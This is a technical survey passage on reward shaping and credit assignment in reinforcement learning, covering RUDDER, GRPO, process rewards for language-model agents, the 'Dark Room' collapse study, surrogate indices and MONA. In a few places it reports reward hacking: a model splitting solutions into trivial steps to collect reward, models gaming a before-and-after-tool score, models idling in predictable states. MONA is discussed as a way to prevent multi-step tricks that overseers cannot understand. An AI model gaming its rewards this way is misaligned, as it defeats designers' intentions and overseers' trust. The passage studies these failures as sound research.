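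Over five runs per task, the method outperformed earlier decomposition methods, including Ren and colleagues', on four robot tasks and six tasks with several agents. On some tasks, it achieved a higher true return than agents trained on the true step rewards. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the additional measures, such as stability. A reward that differs from the task's own can be easier to learn from, but that is not evidence that both rewards have the same optimal policy. Qu and colleagues also prove tighter limits on the learning error, but only if the true reward can be calculated from the chosen measures. If the program leaves out something that matters, the network cannot recover it from the measures.

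### Asking which action led to the outcome

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, leave the rewards where they are and change how much each one counts toward an earlier action. Their method compares two probabilities. One is the policy's probability of taking action a in state x, written π(a|x). The other, h(a|x, y), is the probability that the agent took a in x, given that it later reached state y. The advantage of a is then its immediate reward minus the policy's average immediate reward in x, plus the expected sum of

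(h/π − 1) × (discounted later reward)

over all the later rewards.

Suppose an agent takes a key in half its episodes, then collects a random number of apples, and finally earns 1 if it can enter a locked room. Every episode that reaches the room began with taking the key, so h = 1, π = 0.5 and the ratio is 2. The reward in the room therefore gets a weight of 2 − 1 = 1. Half the episodes reach the room, so the advantage of taking the key is 0.5. This is correct without discounting, because taking the key leads to a reward of 1 and the policy's average is 0.5. For leaving the key behind, the ratio is 0 and the advantage is −0.5. A single successful episode provides evidence about both the action the agent took and the one it did not.

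If the agent's state while collecting an apple does not show whether it has the key, the ratio for the apple rewards is 1, so they have a weight of zero and add no noise to the estimate. But if the state does record the key, every later state reveals the agent's first decision. The ratio for the apple rewards is then 2 or 0, and they add noise to the estimate again.

Learning h is a classification problem in which a network takes an earlier and a later state as input and predicts the action the agent took at the earlier one. Harutyunyan and colleagues also describe a version that uses the episode's return instead of a later state, which may be easier to learn because the return is a single number. They demonstrated the approach on small tasks designed to isolate problems of credit assignment. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning the hindsight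 probabilities from limited data and combining them with a value baseline as open problems. Limited data is a serious problem when successes are rare, because the agent has few examples of what came before them.

### One score spread over many words

When developers train a language model on human preferences, a second network, the reward model, usually scores the finished answer. Each token, a word or part of a word, is an action, so hundreds of actions may share one score. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the score among the tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each token when computing its output. The method averages the weights in the last layer and rescales them to add up to 1. If a five-token answer scores 10 and the weights are 0.2, 0, 0.6, 0 and 0.2, the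 tokens receive 2, 0, 6, 0 and 2.

Chan and colleagues present this as potential-based shaping, where the potential of a partial answer is the final score times the total attention weight of the tokens so far. But the final score and the weights depend on how the answer ends, and the same opening can lead to many different answers, so the potential is not the fixed function of the state that the original theorem requires. It also equals the full score at the end, rather than zero. Their conclusion still holds by a simpler argument, return equivalence. Replacing the final reward with these rewards leaves the total for every finished answer unchanged, and adding them to the final reward doubles every total, so neither can change the ranking of policies.

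They compared the method with two alternatives, one that leaves the score at the end and one that spreads it evenly over the tokens. The table gives the average reward during training.

| Task | All at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

For film reviews, the attention weights clearly helped, and training matched the standard method's best result in less than half as many steps. For summaries, the difference was within the margin of error. For dialogue, spreading the reward evenly across tokens achieved 0.66 of the 0.77 gain, so most of the benefit came from giving rewards earlier rather than from identifying which tokens deserved them. An automated judge also preferred the dialogue model trained with attention weights to the standard one 69% of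 the time. When the researchers required longer film reviews, the standard method often became unstable, while all the versions with a reward for each token remained stable.

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the final score, and a good sentence in a bad answer is penalised along with the rest. *RED* (2024) avoids this by scoring the text after every token and rewarding that token with the change in the reward model's score, much as RUDDER does. This requires no further training of the reward model, but a reward model trained on complete answers may score unfinished sentences inaccurately.

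*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2026) applies redistribution to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. A partial chain can be valued by having the model finish it many times and counting the correct answers. This gives an unbiased estimate but takes too much computation during training. RREDCoT instead divides the chain into segments and computes, at each boundary, how likely the model is to produce the known correct answer and how likely it is to produce a reference solution. A segment's credit depends on how much it raises these two probabilities. The model only evaluates existing text, so the method needs no additional generation and no second model.

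Relying on a reference solution can produce the wrong credits. A model that starts on a different but valid proof may become less likely to write the reference one, and so lose credit for a good step. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that their estimate tends to be too low when it leaves out other correct solutions, and acknowledge that the credits could even be nonsensical if a problem has several very different ones. They assume that such problems are rare, which is more plausible for school-style maths than for open-ended work.

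### Where redistribution fails

A predictor can rely on signs of success that do not cause it. Suppose half the stored episodes come from an early policy that succeeds 20% of the time and never presses a certain useless button. The other half come from a later policy that succeeds 80% of the time and always presses it. The button shows which policy was acting, so the predictor could learn to expect 0.8 after a press and 0.2 otherwise. The agent then earns 0.6 more for pressing the button.

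A correction at the end keeps this mistake from changing the optimal policies, because an agent that presses the button and fails loses the 0.8 it received. But RUDDER's fastest learning method averages only the immediate redistributed rewards, which is correct only when the redistribution is optimal. An agent that learns this way would keep pressing the button. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also describe variants that estimate the remaining redistributed rewards or use eligibility traces. These can correct the error but bring back some of the original difficulty.

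*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) proposes moving reward along a graph of explanations, from an outcome to the events that explain it and then to the events that explain those. The total reward stays the same, but it reaches the real causes only if the explanations are right.

Redistribution also cannot start until the agent has seen different outcomes. If every episode has failed, the best prediction is always zero and every step receives zero reward. A reimplementation of RUDDER in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) therefore trains the predictor only after it has stored more than 256 episodes and recorded at least two different returns. An agent that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of having no success in 256 episodes. Human demonstrations can supply the missing successes. A shaping reward based on the designer's knowledge can guide an agent before its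 first success, but a predictor trained only on the agent's failures cannot.

The predictions also become outdated as the agent improves. Suppose an agent with a key finds the right door only 10% of the time. Taking the key should receive a reward of 0.1. Once the agent finds the door 90% of the time, taking the key should receive 0.9, but an old predictor will still give 0.1 and leave the other 0.9 for the end. The total is correct, but most of the reward is late again. The designer has to keep retraining the predictor on recent episodes, which are scarcest when each episode takes a long time.

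## Progress rewards in the training of language-model agents

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup when a language model is also the agent that learns. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next token. Adding that token to the text gives the next state, so there is no randomness in the transition. The reward is usually zero until the end of the episode, and designers usually set γ = 1 because every episode is finite.

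Few of the progress rewards used on language models meet the conditions for potential-based shaping, although they seem easy to meet in this setup. Any fixed score calculated from the text so far is a function of the state, so it can serve as the potential, and without discounting, the designer mainly has to set the potential to zero at the end. A common training algorithm can also greatly amplify a tiny added reward.

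### How GRPO scores a group of attempts

Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024. Unlike PPO, it does not train a critic to predict returns. Instead, the model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

advantage = (attempt's reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In the basic version, every token of an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Training makes the tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

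Suppose one of four attempts succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each failed attempt has −0.58. If two attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure has −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

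Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of the reward irrelevant, so a success worth 10 leads to the same advantages as a success worth 1. This is convenient when the only reward is for the outcome.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward scores the finished attempt, for instance by comparing an answer with the correct one. A process reward scores intermediate steps, often with a second network called a process reward model.

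DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, is the main evidence that outcome rewards can be enough. Yang and colleagues credit it with showing that reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers can substantially improve mathematical reasoning. A simple rule for checking answers is also harder to exploit than a network that judges reasoning. Step rewards can be exploited even when the steps are judged correctly. For example, one model split its solutions into trivial steps to collect more reward.

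Process rewards are also expensive. Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people label every reasoning step for the PRM800K dataset. Later methods estimate the labels by having a model finish the solution many times from each step, but these labels are often worse than human ones, according to Yang and colleagues' survey.

The argument for process rewards is strongest for long tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 decisions and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the attempt, the model succeeds about 1.2% of the time, and 95% of groups of four attempts contain no success. With 40 decisions, only about one group in 1,900 contains a success. Outcome rewards can only improve a model on tasks it already sometimes completes. Good results on maths questions are therefore weak evidence that outcome rewards would be enough for an agent that must make 40 correct decisions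 in a row.

The two kinds of reward can also work together. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a judge only on pairs of solutions that both reached the correct answer, so that its scores could reflect the quality of the reasoning while a rule checked correctness. Adding the judge's scores during training improved results by 3.9% in the best case among several models and tasks.

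### Success rates as potentials

Several methods from 2026 reward changes in an estimate of progress. Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, estimate progress on maths problems by interrupting the model. Their program divides each solution into eight segments, preferring to cut where the model was unsure of the next token. At each cut, it makes the model answer immediately, in at most 16 tokens, and repeats this several times. The share of correct answers is the potential. Every segment then receives the advantage

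outcome + 0.3 × [γₖΦ(end of segment) − Φ(start of segment)]

where the outcome is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. A final adjustment gives more weight to tokens about which the model was uncertain. The factor γₖ depends on the segment's length and falls from 1 toward 0.9 as the segment gets longer.

Suppose a segment raises the success rate from 0.2 to 0.5. If the segment is very short, the term in brackets is about 0.3. If it is long, the term is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25. A long segment that raises the rate from 0.6 to 0.9 earns 0.21 rather than about 0.3. Length therefore lowers the model's reward, and lowers it more when the model is already likely to be right.

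Ai and colleagues give up policy invariance because they want shorter solutions and the original reward ignores length. They prove a weaker property, which they call task consistency. If the weight on the shaping term is below 0.5, the segment advantages of any correct solution add up to more than those of any incorrect one.

But a model cannot always produce a correct solution, so this property does not ensure that the most accurate policy scores highest. Suppose failures earn 0, long correct solutions earn 0.9 and short ones earn 1. A model that is right 75% of the time with short solutions scores 0.75 on average, while one that is right 80% of the time with long solutions scores 0.72. When Ai and colleagues lowered the minimum γₖ from 0.9 to 0.7, solutions became about a quarter shorter, but accuracy fell sharply.

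With the standard setting, the method was more accurate than GRPO with an outcome reward and used fewer tokens. The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks and includes MRT, an earlier method that uses the same kind of potential.

| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
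| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

Using eight segments instead of one made training about 17% more expensive.

MRT gives each segment the outcome plus a multiple α of [outcome − Φ(start of segment)]. As Ai and colleagues write it, this formula does not encourage a model to get into trouble on purpose. They argue that it does, because success from a low potential earns a larger bonus. But the potential at the start of a segment is fixed before the model writes the segment, so subtracting it favours no particular continuation, and the earlier tokens that led into trouble get none of the later bonus.

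MRT is closer to the original theorem than SHAPE is. Without discounting, potential-based rewards from the start of a segment to the end of the solution add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), which is MRT's bonus if the final potential equals the outcome. On average, the bonus therefore only multiplies the effect of the outcome reward by 1 + α.

SHAPE credits each segment only with its own change in the potential Φ, which measures success when the model has to answer immediately. A segment that sets up a long calculation may therefore earn nothing for its progress. The change in Φ would be a good estimate of the segment's advantage if Φ were the model's true chance of success.

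### Subgoals as potentials

Wang and colleagues, who train agents to operate websites, base their potential on subgoals written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A checker records when the agent completes each subgoal, and progress rises evenly between those steps. Suppose a successful attempt takes nine steps and has three subgoals. The agent completes the first two at steps 2 and 4, and the last one counts as complete at step 9. Progress is then 0.5 at step 3 and 0.87 at step 7. A network learns to predict these numbers, and the agent earns a reward at each step for the change in the prediction.

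The subgoals were a fairly good measure of progress. In the validation attempts, a randomly chosen success had completed a larger share of the subgoals than a randomly chosen failure about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. Attempts that completed every subgoal succeeded 79% of the time, but 40% of successful attempts skipped at least one.

The progress labels come only from successful attempts, so the network may overestimate progress. The training data contains no attempts in which an agent completes the early subgoals and then fails. Even a useless click between two subgoals gets a higher label than the step before it.

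Wang and colleagues give up policy invariance but say that using milestones only as auxiliary rewards guarantees that the agent is not biased against the final goal. Calling a reward auxiliary does not guarantee this.

On WebArena-Lite, training raised the success rate of Gemma 3 12B from 6.4% to 43.0%. This gain reflects the whole training procedure, not just the progress reward. WebRL, an earlier system that uses a judge of final outcomes and a curriculum of generated tasks, reached 38.4%. Comparing the two systems comes closer to isolating the progress reward's effect, but they differ in more than their rewards.

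### Before and after a tool call

In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. They have the model give a short answer just before it uses the tool and again after it has considered the result. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. The value of the tool call is the later score minus the earlier one, so a call that corrects a wrong answer earns 2 and one that changes nothing earns 0.

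The method applies GRPO's calculation separately to these values and to the final answers. It also controls which tokens receive the advantage for the final answer. For example, if a call makes a correct answer wrong, the method penalizes the code and the reasoning after it, but not the correct reasoning before it.

Feng and colleagues argue that subtracting the score before the call from the score after it cancels what the model already knew. A model that writes its conclusion early raises both scores and gains nothing. But the earlier score depends on the model's own reasoning, so the model can increase the difference by lowering that score.

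Suppose all four attempts end with the correct answer, but one had the wrong answer before using the tool. The outcome advantages are all zero. The call values of 2, 0, 0 and 0 give advantages of 1.73 for that attempt and −0.58 for the others. Because these advantages apply to the whole attempt, training makes the mistaken early reasoning more likely and the correct early reasoning less likely. Potential-based shaping prevents this by requiring a starting potential that the agent cannot change.

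Despite this flaw, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1% over twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best of eight similar visual agents. Feng and colleagues describe such agents as trained almost entirely on outcome rewards. But the agents come from separate projects with their own training methods, so the reward alone may not explain the difference.

### When every attempt fails

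Designers often give an added reward a small weight so that it cannot overwhelm the task reward. With GRPO, a small weight doesn't prevent this in a group where every attempt fails. Suppose four failed attempts have shaping totals of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, multiplied by the designer's weight.

| Weight | Rewards | Advantages in GRPO | Advantages without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
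| 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.0015, −0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0015 |

Reducing the weight also reduces the standard deviation, so the two changes cancel. (GRPO programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation fails only for extremely small weights.)

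The shaping reward's weight matters when one attempt in a group succeeds. With rewards of 1, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the advantages are 1.73, −0.55, −0.58 and −0.60, so the shaping reward barely affects them. It therefore has the most influence in groups where every attempt fails, which contain no information about how to succeed.

Strict potential-based shaping would avoid the problem but would not help the model either. All attempts in a group start from the same prompt, so with γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, each attempt's shaping rewards add up to the same total, −Φ(prompt). GRPO's subtraction removes this shared total, and a failed group still provides no signal. Redistributing a final score over the tokens, as Chan and colleagues do, also leaves each attempt's total unchanged.

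When every attempt in a group fails, a progress reward can therefore make their total rewards differ only by breaking a condition of the guarantee, for example by leaving the final potential above zero. Training then favors failed attempts that end at a higher potential. This may be useful if the potential measures progress well, but policy invariance is no longer a reason to trust the reward.

Training programs can also score each step separately instead of adding up the rewards. A step that raises the potential then receives credit even if a later step lowers it again. This can provide a training signal, but without the telescoping sum, shaping is no longer guaranteed to preserve the task's optimal policies.

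### A model that learned to be predictable

In July 2026, an independent researcher showed how badly this can go. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, and success earns 10. At each step, the model also had to predict a few features of what it would observe next, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program compared the prediction with the actual observation and gave it a score Φ from 0 to 1. The model then received

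0.1 × (current score − previous score)

Over an episode, these rewards add up to 0.1 times the difference between the last score and the first, so their total can never exceed 0.1. Although this is small compared with the reward of 10 for success, it may not be harmless, because the score measures the model's own predictions instead of the state, and the program did not set it to zero at the end.

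The program also normalised rewards over individual steps instead of whole attempts, pooling all the steps from four attempts at the same task, up to 200. Suppose all four attempts fail and the prediction score changes on only four of 200 steps, rising by 0.5 on two and falling by 0.5 on the other two. Those steps get rewards of 0.05 and −0.05, and the rest get 0. The standard deviation is about 0.007, so the advantages of the four steps are about 7.1 and −7.1. Wang measured advantages of about 5 to 9 in either direction.

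Success fell to zero after 30 training steps for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 85 for the one with 4 billion and 65 for the one with 8 billion. The two larger models had improved at first. When success reached zero, the models' predictions were perfect and every episode ran to the time limit.

The collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. It also made fewer invalid moves than the healthy model, so a designer who checked only its predictions and the validity of its actions would have thought it was doing very well.

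Wang named the study after a puzzle about theories in which the brain tries to minimise surprise. If the brain does this, it is unclear why animals do not stay in a dark room where nothing unexpected happens. The trained models similarly stayed in familiar places, which are easier to predict, and so succeeded less often. More groups then consisted entirely of failures, and the prediction reward dominates in such groups. Their share rose to 100% in two runs where Wang tracked it.

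### What stopped the collapse

Wang repeated the experiment with one part changed at a time. The table gives the average success rate over the last six evaluations for the 4-billion-parameter model. The values come from single runs.

| Training | Final success |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, weight 0.1 | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, weight 0.03 | 0.0% |
| Prediction reward, weight 0.01 | 1.0% |
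| Prediction reward, groups of 8 | 2.6% |
| Prediction reward, groups of 16 | 0.0% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| Outcome reward only, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward, failed groups left out | 39.6% |
| Random reward with the same variance | 23.4% |
| Prediction reward reduced to zero slowly | 0.0% |
| Prediction reward reduced to zero early | 40.1% |

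The three weights produced maximum advantages of 7.2, 9.1 and 7.3, so reducing the weight tenfold made no real difference. Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the model still did just as well without the prediction reward.

Random rewards hurt performance but did not cause a complete collapse. The model couldn't learn to control them, so training had no particular behaviour to reinforce. Once a model had collapsed, removing the division did not help it recover, because all its attempts at the task failed and the outcome reward gave it nothing to learn from.

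Invalid actions also carried a penalty of 0.1, which GRPO amplifies in the same way, so the size of the advantages alone does not show which reward was responsible for the collapse. But the runs with only an outcome reward had the same penalty and did not collapse, which suggests that the prediction reward was responsible.

Whether training with the prediction reward collapsed also depended on the algorithm. It collapsed with GiGPO, which, like the related GRPO, divides by the standard deviation within a group. It did not collapse with PPO (which uses a critic), RLOO (which subtracts a group average without dividing) or REINFORCE++ (which normalises over the whole training batch). Each result comes from a single run.

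The failure also occurred on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The prediction reward cut success from 60.4% to 1.0% with a small catalogue, and from 29.2% to 0.5% with a large one. Removing the division brought success back to 59.4% with the small catalogue. WebShop gives partial scores, so the problem can occur even when some attempts in a group score above zero. It is enough for the task rewards in a group to differ less than the added rewards.

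Wang also trained the model to reproduce the correct prediction text instead of rewarding it. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.3% this way, but it reached 76.0% when trained on predictions shuffled between steps and 73.4% when trained on random words in the same format. The benefit therefore came from the additional training, not from learning to predict the environment. With the 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs on the correct predictions collapsed to zero.

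The study is a single-author preprint that covers one model family, with about a quarter of the usual training. Small differences in the table mean little, because three runs with only the outcome reward ranged from 39.1% to 51.6%. The collapse is much better established. Outside an artificial environment where success was already close to chance, all eleven runs that kept the prediction reward and GRPO's usual division collapsed.

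The amplification applies to any added reward, but the behaviour it encourages depends on what that reward measures, so a progress reward need not make a model seek out predictable situations. A potential that closely tracks the chance of success would push the model toward the task, whereas the model could make accurate predictions without attempting the task.

### Keeping only the final reward

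Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, prove that shaping is safe in their setting but choose not to use it. They leave the language model unchanged and train a small controller to choose the model's next action, which can be to observe, retrieve information, call a tool, or write, check, revise or submit a draft.

Their theorem applies the usual guarantee to tasks with a fixed maximum number of steps and no discounting, where the potential may change from step to step but is zero at the end. They also prove that a bonus for a particular operation can change which policy is optimal. For instance, a controller rewarded for checking may keep checking work that is already correct.

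The controller learns from recorded attempts. The program subtracts the average score for a task from the score of each attempt at that task, and gives more weight to attempts that scored above average. It does not divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in score remain small.

The learned controller raised scores over the original fixed procedures by 18.2 percentage points on customer-service tasks, 13.2 on database tasks and 10.0 on coding. Each test used only 20 new tasks, and the same scoring method produced both the training rewards and the final results.

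Yi and Song use only the final reward because they want the controller to learn from task outcomes which operations are useful. They also have little reason to add a potential, because their training method uses only the total score of an attempt. For attempts that start from the same state, subtracting the average score would therefore remove any potential that satisfies their theorem, as it does in GRPO.

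## When the stated outcome is wrong or is never observed

Policy invariance guarantees that the shaped reward has the same optimal policies as the task reward, whether or not the task reward describes what the designer wanted. This limitation matters most for late consequences, which designers often measure badly or cannot measure at all during training.

### A wrong reward stays wrong

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best for the task reward as written. If that policy is not the one the designer intended, an agent that learns the shaped task perfectly will still do the wrong thing, and it will start doing so sooner if the shaping works well.

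For example, suppose a faulty sensor in the corridor gives the agent a reward of 0.2 every time it bumps into the wall in state 0. With γ = 0.9, bumping forever returns 2. Even in state 3, one step from the goal, walking back to bump the wall forever returns 1.458, while finishing returns only 1. If the designer uses the ideal potential, which is the optimal value function of this faulty task, stepping left from state 3 gives a shaped reward of 0 and finishing gives 1 − 1.458 = −0.458, so the agent can learn from a single move to avoid the goal.

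A designer would more likely use the values of the intended task, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, as the potential. Finishing from state 3 then earns 0 and stepping left earns −0.19, so the agent may go to the goal for many episodes. But the fault remains, because each bump still earns 0.127 after shaping, and an agent that explores enough will discover that bumping is better. No potential-based reward can change the optimal policy, so the designer has to repair the task with a different kind of change, such as a penalty of 0.2 per bump.

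### An outcome that comes after training stops

If the real consequence comes after the training episode ends, the task reward is zero at every step, so every policy has a task return of zero. Potential-based shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from each of these returns. Every policy then has the same shaped return, −Φ(start), which gives the agent no basis for choosing between them.

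Suppose the agent starts in state 1 of the corridor, where the potentials are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, and every episode ends after two moves. The goal is three moves away, so the agent never reaches it.

| Moves | Final state | Shaped return with Φ = 0 at the cut-off | Shaped return with Φ left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 3 | −1 | 1.43 |
| Right, left | 1 | −1 | −0.19 |
| Left, right | 1 | −1 | −0.19 |
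| Left, left | 0 | −1 | −1 |

If the potential is set to zero at the end of the episode, every route returns −1. If the designer leaves the final potential in place, the agent learns to move right, as the designer wants. But the potential is then the agent's only objective, so if the designer had mistakenly given state 0 the highest potential, the agent would have learned to move left, and more training would not have corrected it.

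Any added reward that keeps every policy optimal must leave them all tied, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one over another. A designer who wants intermediate rewards to stand in for an unseen outcome therefore needs a reward that changes which policies are optimal. Whether the agent then does the right thing depends on how well that reward predicts the outcome.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour

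A designer who can't write down the right reward can use a program to infer one from people's behaviour or preferences. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of the reward can be recovered this way if the data is unlimited and people behave exactly as the program's model of them predicts. Even then, it is often impossible to tell from the data whether potential shaping has been added to the reward.

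| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Actions of someone who makes costly mistakes less often | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and rewards for moves the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of episodes | Only rewards for impossible moves |

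Comparing parts of episodes reveals more because shaping changes the return of a part by an amount that depends on where it ends. People's mistakes are also informative if they are more common when two options are close in value. Suppose a safe action earns 1 and a gamble earns 3 or 0 with equal probability. Error-free comparisons show only that 3 beats 1 and 1 beats 0, which would also be true if the larger prize were 1.5. But the gamble is worth 1.5 on average in the first case and 0.75 in the second, so it is the better choice only in the first. In the usual model of noisy comparisons, a person would prefer 3 to 1 about 88% of the time but 1.5 to 1 only about 62% of the time, so the frequency of mistakes distinguishes the two cases.

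The ambiguity is harmless if the designer uses the inferred reward only to find an optimal policy in the same environment, because every reward that fits any of the four kinds of data in the table has the same optimal policies there. But the ambiguity can mislead a designer who reads the reward as a description of what people value. In the shaped corridor, for instance, entering the goal earns −2, so the designer might conclude that people want to avoid the goal.

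It becomes a serious problem when the environment's dynamics change. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data leaves S′-redistribution undetermined, an action's average reward in the new environment can take any value wherever its outcome probabilities have changed. In the earlier example of S′-redistribution, raising one outcome's probability from 50% to 60% changed an action's average reward by 0.2. The added and subtracted amounts would fit the data equally well if they were a hundred times as large or had their signs swapped, so the error could have any size and either sign.

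This result assumes that rewards can depend on the next state. If the program stores only one reward for each state and action, S′-redistribution is impossible, but potential shaping can then change which policy is best when the dynamics change. Suppose the program has stored the shaped corridor rewards this way, including 0.9 for choosing "right" in state 0, and someone reverses the controls. Choosing "right" in state 0 now drives the agent into the wall and still earns 0.9, the highest reward available, so the best policy is to do it forever. If the shaping reward had depended on the state the agent reached, it would not have affected which policy was best, because the original theorem holds for any dynamics.

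### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

Economists have a method for estimating long-term effects before the outcomes can be observed. Suppose a school system wants to know whether smaller classes raise graduation rates, but has only test scores so far. The method in *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines an experiment that shows how class size affects test scores with older records that show how scores relate to graduation. The surrogate index is the long-term outcome predicted from a student's early results and background, using the older records. The average effect of smaller classes on this index is the estimate of their effect on graduation.

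If smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, and the graduation rate is predicted to rise by 0.5 percentage points for each maths point and 0.3 for each reading point, the estimated increase in the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The first is that the treated and untreated groups in the experiment are comparable, as they are under random assignment. The second, surrogacy, is that once we know the early results and background, knowing who received the treatment does not help us predict the outcome. The third is that early results predict the outcome equally well in both datasets. Athey and colleagues point out that we cannot test surrogacy with these datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

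Surrogacy fails if smaller classes also improve skills, such as persistence, that raise later earnings but don't fully show up in test scores. It would fail in the same way in the corridor with the key if the index used only the agent's position.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training experiment in California with nine years of data. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and predicted them from the first six quarters, using records from three other sites. The predictions came close to the measured effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller. This is encouraging, but all four sites ran the same programme in the same state. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

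Online companies have more experience with this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, 15 online platforms and four universities, where participants mostly agreed that short-term and long-term effects seldom have opposite signs. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time, though two months is much shorter than nine years. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more, shorter experiments outweighs the lower reliability of each.

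A well-built index can also do better than raw early results. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month of data, estimates from an index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. A policy chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice.

The failures can be serious, however. Facebook removed some quality rules, including rules against clickbait, from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active. Early and late results can also share a hidden cause. For example, people with more free time use a service more both now and later, so records can exaggerate how much increasing early use would help. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental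 Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this can happen even when the whole effect passes through the early results. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a method for handling such hidden causes.

An index is riskier as a training reward than as a way to evaluate a few fixed options. One workshop participant described a correlation between activity after 7 days and activity after 60 days. A team could exploit it by sending notifications every 7 days, which would raise 7-day activity without making people more likely to stay. A reinforcement learning agent searches for such opportunities automatically. Even if the index's errors are random, the best-looking of 1,000 equally good policies will score about 3.2 standard deviations too high. The agent also keeps acting after the early measurements. Sigerson and colleagues note that a permanent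 change to a service violates surrogacy because it likewise continues to affect users after the experiment.

### Approval instead of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, avoid training on late outcomes altogether. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximises only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge the action without seeing its consequences. Training never passes a later reward back to an earlier action, so the agent has no incentive to prepare a trick that pays off several steps later.

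Farquhar and colleagues describe approval as a kind of reward shaping, but the short horizon changes its effect. In the corridor with a two-move limit, moving right from state 1 earns a shaping reward of 0.8 and moving left earns −1. Later rewards cancel this difference over the whole episode, but an agent that maximises only the next reward moves right. This agent can therefore learn from an overseer's judgement even if the outcome is never observed, but it cannot correct a bad judgement by looking further ahead.

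The MONA paper proves that if approval equals the expected value of the next state under an optimal policy, the agent's policy is optimal for the task. If approval equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Cheng and colleagues' method has the same form when λ = 0. They then lengthen the horizon to remove the errors in the guessed values, whereas MONA keeps it short to rule out plans the overseer would not understand.

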